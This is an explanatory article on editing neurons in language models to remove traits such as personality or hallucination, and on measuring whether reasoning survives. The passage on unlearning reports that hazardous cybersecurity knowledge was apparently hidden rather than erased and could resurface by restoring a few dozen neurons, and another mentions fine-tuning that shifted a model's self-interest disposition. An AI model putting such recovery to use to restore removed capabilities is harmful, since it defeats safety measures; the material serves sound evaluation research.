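# Does removing a trait by editing neurons in a language model spare its reasoning ability?

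## What does it mean to remove a trait by editing neurons?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Researchers have found small units inside these models, called neurons by loose analogy with brain cells, whose activity correlates with particular traits, such as answering agreeably or inventing facts. Switching these neurons off, or turning their activity up or down, can change the trait.

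An edit that removes an unwanted trait is useful only if the model still works afterwards, and it may not. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing personality-editing method called NPTI to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Before the edits, the model solved about 75% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. The edits lowered its score by between 5 and 66 percentage points, depending on the trait and the direction of the edit.

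### From text to the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on each token position separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it.

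This running total is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred because it stresses that every layer only adds. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector that the model looked up at the start. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

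Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one part's contribution and let the rest of the computation continue. For the same reason, an edit can do harm far from where it was made. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so every later layer works from the altered total. In a long chain of reasoning, the model also feeds its altered output back in as input hundreds of times.

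### What a neuron adds

A neuron here means one hidden unit in an MLP. For each token it has a single number, its activation, and this is also how Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use the word. Two sets of weights belong to each neuron. The input weights determine how large the activation is, by measuring how well the incoming stream matches a pattern that the neuron acquired in training. The output weights form a vector that is the same whatever the text. The model multiplies this output vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream. With $s_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ for its output vector, the whole MLP comes to

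$$m = \sum_j s_j v_j$$

Many recent models use a "gated" MLP, in which two sets of input weights together determine each neuron's activation. As *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes, the neuron's output is still that activation multiplied by one fixed vector.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked at the AI company Anthropic, describe a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards the word "John", whether the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about the John who is credited with one of the Gospels. Its activation is negative in these cases, so the model adds the reverse of the neuron's output vector. Switching this neuron off to make the model worse at password cracking would also interfere with a fact about the Bible, so how common such neurons are matters a good deal for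 neuron editing.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a stream of only two numbers. (Real streams have hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.) Take a neuron with output vector (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 2. It adds

$$2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$$

A researcher can edit the neuron by changing its activation. Setting the activation to zero leaves (0, 0), so the neuron adds nothing. Replacing it with its average over many texts, say 0.5, leaves (0.3, 0.4). Halving it, from 2 to 1, leaves (0.6, 0.8). These edits change the size of the neuron's contribution but not its direction. If the neuron's activation is typically 0.5, later layers have adapted to a small, constant contribution of (0.3, 0.4). Using the average keeps that contribution and removes only what was specific to the current token, whereas zeroing removes both.

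If the final matrix scores a word by adding the two numbers in the stream, the neuron originally raised that word's score by 2.8. Zeroing the neuron reduces this contribution to 0, replacing its value with the average reduces it to 0.7, and halving it reduces it to 1.4. These figures cover only the neuron's direct effect on the score and ignore a rescaling step that real models apply. Later layers also respond to the change and may amplify it or compensate for it.

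### Ways of intervening

Researchers call removing a unit's contribution "ablation," and they do it in several ways. The table lists these methods alongside other interventions relevant to whether a model keeps its reasoning ability.

| Intervention | What researchers do | What the example neuron then adds | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | They set the activation to zero. | (0, 0) | No |
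| Mean ablation | They replace the activation with its average over many texts. | (0.3, 0.4) | No |
| Swapped-in ablation | They replace the activation with its value on another input. | (−0.6, −0.8), if that value is −1 | No |
| Activation scaling | They multiply the activation by a chosen factor. | (0.6, 0.8), if the factor is one half | No |
| Steering | They add or subtract a direction in the model's activations. | Depends on where they add it | No |
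| Model editing | They change a small part of the weights to alter a fact or behaviour. | Depends on the new weights | Yes |
| Unlearning | They change a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. | Depends on the new weights | Yes |

Ablation, scaling and steering, in their usual form, act only while the model runs. Without that extra step, the original model returns, trait included. In their survey of these methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count this reversibility as an advantage, along with low resource use. Model editing and unlearning change the model itself, so the change persists when someone saves and shares it. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because overwriting a neuron's output vector with zeros in the weights has exactly the same effect as holding its activation at zero on every token.

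Zero ablation is the simplest and most intuitive of these tools. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that it can push a model into states that never arise in normal use. Its results can also be ambiguous. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a team found neurons that were active mainly on Chinese text and set them to zero, and the model switched to writing in English. It is hard to tell from the output alone whether the model had lost the ability to write Chinese or only the tendency to.

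Steering usually starts from two collections of text, one that shows a trait and one that shows its opposite. Researchers average the model's activations over each collection, subtract one average from the other, and add some multiple of the difference while the model runs. Often they add it to the residual stream, where it belongs to no neuron in particular. Zheng and colleagues instead apply it to about 0.5% of the neurons, which makes their method steering and neuron editing at once. For each neuron $i$ that they select, the new activation is

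$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \gamma s_i$$

where $h_i$ is the old activation, $s_i$ is that neuron's share of the difference between the averages, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. (Here $s_i$ is a difference, not an activation as in the MLP formula.) With $\gamma = 0.8$, a value they use, and a difference of −1, the example neuron's activation would go from 2 to 1.2, and it would add (0.72, 0.96).

Unlearning works by further training against two goals at once. In the formulation of *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), the new weights minimise

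$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term is low when the model has lost the targeted material, the second is low when it still does well on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Many model-editing methods include a term like the second. However, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, observe that the material to preserve is far larger than the material to remove, and that nobody writes it down in full. If the retained examples contain no multi-step problems, nothing in the objective directly protects the ability to solve them.

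### Traits and abilities

A trait is a disposition to respond in a certain way, while an ability is something a model can succeed at, such as reasoning through problems that need several inferential steps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formulates this distinction mathematically. In its formulation, more of an ability never hurts, but too much or too little of a disposition can. The paper gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 offer is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. Someone too reckless or too timid would miss it, even if they could calculate these averages.

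For an ability of level $\theta$ and a task of difficulty $b$, they use a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets how steep it is. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half. For a disposition the task has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the formula becomes

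$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

which is a hill: success becomes likely above the lower limit and unlikely again above the upper one. The factor $A$ scales the top of the hill to 1. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the second curve drops out and the formula for an ability returns.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since developed measures for 28 dispositions. These include the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the tendency to make claims without the necessary information, which is close to what people mean when they say that a model hallucinates.

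Ability and disposition are easy to distinguish in principle but much harder to separate in a test result, because a score reflects both. An edit that made a model extremely hesitant might lead it to withhold answers to sums it could do, lowering its mathematics score without reducing its ability. Conversely, a model that gives fewer false answers after an edit may just be giving fewer answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted a model's performance better from abilities and dispositions together than from either alone, as one would expect if scores reflect both.

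### Gone, hidden or broken

If a trait no longer shows up after an edit, it may be gone, meaning the model no longer contains whatever produced it. It may instead be hidden, so that a different prompt or a small further change brings it back. Or the model may be broken, having lost the trait along with much else. These outcomes can overlap, as when a model keeps a hidden trait but loses some of its arithmetic.

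In unlearning, the ideal is an edited model that is indistinguishable from one that never saw the unwanted data. Checking this for a set of documents takes a lot of compute. The standard is hard even to state for a trait. Romero and colleagues think that models most likely pick up personality from training text by people of many personalities and cultures, so there is no obvious set of documents to leave out.

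Studies of knowledge removal have repeatedly found that the knowledge was hidden rather than erased. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on an ordinary multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. The report adds that in several models, each with about 460,000 neurons, returning a few dozen neurons to their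 earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

A single successful recovery proves that an edit hid a trait rather than removing it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove removal, because another attempt might succeed. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about personal data. It also applies to traits, since a model may still have agreeableness that a questionnaire no longer detects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) raises the same concern about steering, which may suppress the visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation.

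Editing a few units can wreck a language model, and the damage can appear suddenly and be obvious. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose loss would do this. In a model with about 70 billion parameters, they needed to mask only three. When they asked it for the capital of France, "Paris" had a probability of 74% with one unit masked and 46% with two, which still made it the top answer. With all three masked, it dropped to 30,698th place. They count far more than the hidden units described above as neurons, so the result does not mean that a model depends on any three MLP neurons.

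Milder breakage is easier to miss. Unintended loss of an ability is called collateral damage, and the GSM8K losses that Zheng and colleagues measured are an example. The editing method that caused those losses averages 9.86 out of 10 for fluency on the same Llama model, as scored by another language model. Someone chatting with the edited model would see the intended personality and good prose, and might miss the loss if they never gave it a mathematics problem.

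Researchers now describe damage to language models with terms that neurologists use for selective damage. A single dissociation is damage that impairs one function and spares another, such as an edit that removes agreeableness and leaves GSM8K scores unchanged. A double dissociation adds a second case, in which damage impairs the function that was spared in the first case and spares the one that was impaired. A single dissociation would be enough for a practical repair, but neurologists have traditionally wanted a double dissociation before inferring that two functions are separate.

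## How are the neurons behind a trait found, and do they cause it?

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 460,000 neurons. To find those associated with a trait, researchers usually compare the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't, and keep the neurons whose activity differs most. This shows only a correlation. To test whether the neurons cause the trait, researchers have to change them and see whether the trait changes too. Those experiments have given mixed results.

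### Comparing activity on two kinds of text

Deng, Tang and colleagues developed NPTI, the method behind the GSM8K losses mentioned earlier, in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024). With help from ChatGPT, they built a set of 180,000 questions about everyday situations, around 36,000 for each Big Five trait. One question offers a choice between joining a group fitness class and exercising alone at home. The model answers such questions once when instructed to be extraverted and once when instructed to be introverted.

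Of the two factors that a gated MLP multiplies to get a neuron's activation, NPTI looks only at the one called the gate. For each neuron $j$, it counts how often the gate $g_{j,t}$ is above zero over the $n$ tokens that the model writes, and then subtracts one frequency from the other:

$$\text{Pr}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g_{j,t} > 0], \qquad \delta_j = \text{Pr}_j^{+} - \text{Pr}_j^{-}$$

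The plus sign stands for extraverted answers and the minus sign for introverted ones. If a neuron's gate is positive on 62% of tokens in extraverted answers and 50% in introverted answers, then $\delta_j = 0.12$. This is above the threshold of 0.10, so the neuron counts as an extraversion neuron. A neuron with $\delta_j$ below −0.10 counts as an introversion neuron. To make the model more extraverted, Deng and colleagues raise the gates of the extraversion neurons and cap those of the introversion neurons at zero.

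Counting this way ignores how large the gate's value is, so a gate that rises from 0.01 to 5 counts as unchanged. The threshold also selects many neurons. Zheng and colleagues found that NPTI modifies more than 21,000 neurons on average for each direction of a trait in Llama.

Their own method, DPN-LE, compares sizes. It takes 1,000 questions per trait, pairs them with high-trait and low-trait personality descriptions, and records each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It then computes Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

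$$d_j = \frac{\bar{s}_j^{\,+} - \bar{s}_j^{\,-}}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{(\sigma_j^{+})^2 + (\sigma_j^{-})^2}{2}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but in the layer where Llama's activity first separates by personality, 21% to 41% of neurons exceed it, depending on the trait. So DPN-LE also requires the raw difference in mean activation, $|\bar{s}_j^{\,+} - \bar{s}_j^{\,-}|$, to be among the largest 0.5%.

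A neuron can meet one requirement and fail the other. A neuron that averages 0.3 on high-trait prompts and 0.1 on low-trait prompts, with a spread of 0.2, has $d = 1$ but a difference of only 0.2. One that averages 3 and 1, with a spread of 4, has a difference of 2 but $d = 0.5$. In practice, the size requirement almost entirely determines which neurons are selected. In the two cases that Zheng and colleagues plotted, chosen because they were the noisiest, Cohen's $d$ removed only 1–4% of the neurons that had already passed on size, leaving about 70 per layer.

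It makes sense that so many neurons differ, since the two sets of prompts differ in more than the trait. A neuron that responds to words like "outgoing" in the instructions, or to the exclamation marks in a lively answer, could pass either method's test.

### Training a classifier to pick the neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucination. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without declining to answer. Another language model marked the tokens that contained the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not weaken the signal.

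They then measured each neuron's share of its layer's output, a quantity known as CETT. In the notation used earlier, where neuron $j$ adds $s_j v_j$ to an MLP output $m$, it is

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert s_j v_j \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The example neuron from the previous section adds (1.2, 1.6), a vector of length 2. If the whole MLP output has length 10, its CETT is 0.2.

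These shares, averaged over the answer tokens, form a list $x$ with one entry per neuron. A classifier predicts from the list whether an answer is a hallucination, with probability $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per neuron. Training chooses the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

with $y_i = 1$ for the answer tokens of hallucinated answers and 0 for everything else, including the filler. The last term, an L1 penalty, charges for every weight that isn't zero and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons", usually fewer than one in a thousand. On new trivia questions, classifiers using them were right 70–84% of the time in six models, compared with 56–68% for classifiers built on equally many random neurons.

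Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This screens out some sets of neurons whose suppression would obviously damage the model, but it doesn't test multi-step reasoning.

### Estimating a neuron's effect from a gradient

All of these methods measure what accompanies a trait. Attribution patching instead estimates what each neuron does to an output. It is a shortcut for activation patching, in which researchers make the same replacement as in swapped-in ablation, from $s_j$ to the value $s_j'$ on a contrasting prompt, and record the change in some score $M$. The score could be how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" when someone asks for a favour. Doing this exactly takes a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching uses a straight-line estimate:

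$$\hat{\Delta}_j = (s_j' - s_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j}$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron. *AtP* (2024) explains that two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score all the neurons on a pair of prompts.

The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant from $s_j$ to $s_j'$. Suppose the score is the S-shaped curve $\sigma(s_j)$ and the activation goes from 2 to 0. The slope at 2 is about 0.105, so the estimated change is −0.21. The actual change, from 0.88 to 0.50, is −0.38.

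Errors in practice can be as large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with true effects for connections between parts of a model. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. To reduce such errors, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature that a straight line misses. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, a small older model, so measuring a few effects exactly can remove much of it. Attribution patching is best for shortlisting neurons, which researchers can then test by actually changing them. It also requires measuring the trait as a single number, which is easier for a yes-or-no answer than for the tone of a whole reply.

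### Why a neuron can predict a trait without causing it

Some neurons respond to things that merely accompany a trait. Models tend to invent facts about unfamiliar names, so a neuron that responds to rare names will often be active during hallucinations, even if its output doesn't affect whether the model guesses.

Other neurons do contribute to the trait, but each may be only one of many that do. If 1,000 neurons all responded to unfamiliar names and each supplied a thousandth of the push towards guessing, any one of them might predict hallucinations well, but zeroing ten would remove only 1% of the push.

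The L1 penalty makes this problem harder to see. When several neurons' activations are correlated, the penalty tends to keep one of the neurons, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the rest. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the H-neuron procedure on a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Of the 22 neurons it selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out. The list of H-neurons may therefore be short more because of the penalty than because few neurons in the model are associated with hallucination.

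Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found even more redundancy in four models that answered medical questions. They measured how well classifiers detected hallucinations by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one (0.5 is guessing). In one model, their best classifier reached 0.808, and a classifier restricted to 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.807. Selecting neurons carefully helped only when the classifier used fewer than about 50.

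These methods can also miss a neuron that the model may need to express the trait. If the neuron is equally active on both kinds of text, then $\delta_j = 0$ and $d_j = 0$, and it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart.

### The dispute over hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues tested for causation by multiplying the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measuring how readily six models went along with things they should have resisted. In one test, they asked questions with false premises, such as one about cats' feathers. In another, they told the model "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not smoothly. In the smallest model, giving in to incorrect feedback first rose and then fell. The researchers concluded that the neurons cause a general tendency to comply,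 of which hallucination is one form. They compared H-neurons with random neurons for detecting hallucinations, but describe no such control for scaling the activations.

Four studies in 2026 intervened on hallucination neurons and did include random controls. Two were the studies by Cavus and colleagues and by Vankadaru and colleagues. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) used questions from six fields, including law, finance and computer code. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studied invented references to academic papers.

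| Study | Intervention | Measure | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Zeroed under 0.1% of neurons in three models | Change in hallucination rate | +0.0019 (p = 0.316) | About 0 |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Steered neurons in one layer of each of four models | Size of the change in output | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Chen and colleagues | Zeroed 224 neurons linked to false titles in one model | Correct titles (76.3% before) | 82.8% | 59.9% |
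| Cavus and colleagues | Zeroed 9 neurons in Gemma | Correct answers (49.6% before) | 47.2% | 48.2% |

Only Chen and colleagues got the hoped-for improvement. They also raised the accuracy of author names by 6.2 points by zeroing a separate set of neurons. But they tested only about 100 references, and the advantage over random neurons across five kinds of detail fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Much of the gap in titles between the selected and random neurons comes from the random condition, which lost 16 points. That is a large drop from switching off at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons, so noise is a serious possibility in such a small test. When they multiplied the title neurons by four, correct titles fell to 4.7%, but correct author names also fell to zero, which looks more like general damage to the model than a greater tendency to invent references.

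Cavus and colleagues interpret their result as support for a causal effect because the drop from 49.6% to 47.2% was statistically significant and larger than the drop with random neurons. But suppressing the supposed hallucination neurons made the answers slightly worse rather than better. Their significance test also compared the edited model with the unedited one, not with the random control. They did not check other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the effect.

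Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are "diagnostic markers" of hallucination but not sufficient "causal levers". They also note that Gao and colleagues measured compliance, not factual accuracy. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. Suppressing a neuron can't supply a fact that the model never learned. At best it could make the model admit that it doesn't know. Most of Vaddi and Vaddi's questions were multiple-choice or asked for a label, and they counted a wrong choice as a hallucination, so a model that had become less willing to guess had little chance to show it. Cavus and colleagues scored a refusal as a wrong answer, so Gemma's accuracy could have fallen because suppression made it more cautious.

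The evidence that these few neurons control factual errors is therefore weak. It is more plausible that they control compliance, but that claim still needs to be tested by editing randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

### Changing what a probe detects

Personality edits can change what a model writes. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zheng and colleagues' method raised the average personality score from 5.99 to 8.89 out of 10, as judged by another language model. They compared it with prompts and other editing methods but not with edits to random neurons, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons matters.

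An effect inside the model is weaker evidence. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave several models the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked them to name the trait that each statement concerned. They selected neurons by average precision. For each neuron, they sorted the statements from highest activation to lowest and checked how near the top the statements about a given trait came. If a trait had just two statements and they came first and fourth, the average precision would be

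$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{4}\right) = 0.75$$

and a neuron that put all of a trait's statements at the top would score 1.

They then took the 30% of neurons that scored highest for a target trait and set them to about the highest values they normally reach, and they set the neurons for the statement's true trait to about their lowest. To see the effect inside the model, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the trait from the residual stream. For some traits, editing a single layer of Llama switched the probe's prediction to the target trait more than 80% of the time.

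The model's own answers were harder to change. Editing neurons in that one layer almost never made the model name the target trait. Editing 30% of neurons across the whole model worked up to about half the time, depending on the trait, but when the target was agreeableness or neuroticism, the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. A probe can pick up any pattern that distinguishes the traits, but later layers may not use that pattern to choose a word. Even full success would have changed only how the model labels a trait in a statement, not the personality it displays.

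### Checking the trait before the reasoning

Zeroing the neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi selected hardly changed anything they measured, so it would probably leave a model's GSM8K score intact too. Because an edit with no effect would also leave the score stable, a stable score is evidence that removing a trait spares reasoning only if the edit reduces the trait in what the model writes, and reduces it more than the same edit to random neurons does.

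Showing that an edit spares reasoning also requires measuring the trait and the reasoning at the same edit strength. Zheng and colleagues tested GSM8K with their strength setting $\gamma$ at 0.8, where the average personality score on Llama was 8.02. Their best average, 9.11, appears to come from settings tuned separately for each trait and direction, some as high as 1.5. The GSM8K scores therefore don't show how the larger personality change would affect reasoning.

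## How can damage to reasoning be measured?

Researchers can check whether an edit spared reasoning by comparing the model's scores on a reasoning test before and after the edit. Similar scores may mean that the edit did no harm, that it was too weak to change anything, or that the test was too easy or too short to reveal a real loss. To rule out the last two explanations, researchers need several kinds of test, other edits for comparison, and a decision in advance about how large a loss would matter.

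### Confirming that the trait has fallen

A trait score varies slightly between measurements because the model words its answers differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked 40 combinations of model and settings the same questions twice. One set of questions tested self-interest, defined as whether the model turned down resources or access that its task didn't require. The two self-interest scores for the same combination typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point change after an edit might not be due to the edit.

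The result can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a Qwen model further on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave acceptable answers about self-interest 1.2 points less often than the copy, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. An edit could appear to remove a trait when the model reasons first, yet leave it in place when the model answers directly, so the trait needs testing with reasoning on and off.

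### Comparing with other edits

If the GSM8K score falls after an edit, the trait neurons may contribute to reasoning, or editing any neurons may lower the score. A random-neuron control, which makes the same edit to an equal number of neurons picked at random from the same layers, helps distinguish these explanations. The layers have to match because some are far more fragile than others. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deleting a single layer could sharply lower GSM8K scores, but only certain layers had this effect, and they differed between models.

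Comparing the trait neurons with one random set isn't enough, because that set might happen to do unusual damage. If the trait neurons are no different from the others, the chance that they do more damage than every one of $k$ random sets is $1/(k+1)$. With 19 random sets, that chance is 5%.

Even then, the trait neurons may differ from the random ones in how much they add to the residual stream. Some selection methods favour neurons whose activation changes a lot, and zeroing a very active neuron removes more than zeroing a less active one. A stricter control also matches the neurons on the typical length of the vector each one adds.

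A random control doesn't show that the damage is acceptable. If the trait edit and the random edits all lower the GSM8K score by 10 points, the trait neurons have no special role in reasoning, but the edited model is still 10 points worse.

The strength of the edit also matters, because harm can appear suddenly as strength increases. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data. With reasoning on, the self-interest score barely moved at shares up to 75%, then fell by 8.7 points at 90% and by 12.1 at 100%, so a test at 75% alone would have missed the harm. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, a study of damage to language skills, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one component at a time. They compared components only at the same layer and severity. Neuron edits can be tested in the same way, by measuring the trait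 and the reasoning score at each strength.

These measurements also let us compare two methods fairly, by their loss in reasoning at an equal change in the trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A lowers agreeableness by 3 points on a ten-point scale and the GSM8K score by 8 points, while method B lowers them by 1 and 2 points. If method B were strengthened until it also lowered agreeableness by 3 points, it might lower the GSM8K score by 12, more than method A. Zheng and colleagues report smaller GSM8K losses for their personality edits than for NPTI. But the best average trait score they report for their method is 9.11, compared with 9.43 for NPTI, so some of the advantage may come from a weaker edit.

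### Damage that common tests don't detect

Many studies of damaged or compressed models report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability $p_t$ to the token that actually comes at position $t$, its perplexity over $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

and lower is better. Because this is an average, a few bad errors can disappear in it. Imagine a solution of 200 tokens, of which five contain the results of calculations. If an edit lowers the probability of each of these five from 0.95 to 0.60 and leaves the others alone, perplexity rises by only about 1%. The chance of getting all five right falls from 77% to 8%.

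In real models too, perplexity can fail to track reasoning accuracy. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that perplexity tracked accuracy on tests of fluency but not on tests of reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which attention components to delete. In two of the models tested, the method that resulted in lower accuracy also resulted in better prediction of chains of reasoning, so perplexity would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. However, the accuracy gaps in those two models were less certain than those in the smaller models. Fluency ratings are no more reliable, since NPTI's edits left the model fluent while its GSM8K scores fell.

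Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, have a different weakness. The model often has to produce only one letter, so small errors have no chance to build up. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, accuracy on a one-step question falls by 2 points. On a problem that requires 20 correct steps, it falls from 82% to 54%. This simplified calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself, but it fits the results of deleting single layers, which can ruin GSM8K and coding scores while affecting classification tests much less. Also, a model that had lost all its ability would still score about 25% by guessing among four options.

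A test can also be too hard or too easy to show damage clearly. In the formula given earlier, the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. If $a = 1$ and an edit lowers ability by 0.5, success drops from 95% to 92% on easy tasks (where $\theta - b = 3$ before the edit), from 5% to 3% on hard tasks ($\theta - b = -3$), and from 50% to 38% on tasks whose difficulty equals the model's original ability. The most informative tests are therefore those that the unedited model gets about half right.

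HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, was too hard to be very useful in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. The unedited Llama model gave exactly the right answer only 13% of the time. NPTI edits towards the low end of each trait reduced scores by an average of 41 points on GSM8K but only 1.5 on HotpotQA. The low starting score explains some of this difference but perhaps not all of it, since a drop in the same proportion as on GSM8K would have been 7 points.

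The last problem is the program that marks the answers. It typically searches the model's text for a final number in an expected format, and may count the answer as wrong if it doesn't find one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the answer, and a small Qwen model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. An edit that makes a model wordier could lower its score in the same way. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution*, the more harmful method of deletion lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but the share of answers in a usable format also fell to between 56% and 64%, so the accuracy figure mixes failures of reasoning with failures of formatting.

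However, unreadable answers should not simply be discarded, because some of them reflect failed reasoning. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) describes a heavily pruned model that kept repeating that Beethoven leads the orchestra and is therefore a conductor, until it reached the length limit. It never gave an answer in the right format, but it had also stopped making progress on the problem. Discarding such cases would make the edited model look better than it is, because the remaining answers would come mostly from easier problems. It is more informative to report how many answers the model finished, how many contained a readable result, and how many were correct.

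### Long chains of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Recent evidence suggests that problems needing the longest chains show damage first. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) deleted 22.9% of the neurons in every MLP of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, choosing neurons that contributed little on the model's own solutions. They then tested the model on GSM8K, the 500 harder problems in MATH-500, and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

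| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Thinking tokens before | Thinking tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 85.7% | 386 | 799 |
| MATH-500 | 92.9% | 89.8% | 3,274 | 3,780 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 42.3% | 12,781 | 16,497 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.1% | 28.8% | 14,318 | 17,321 |

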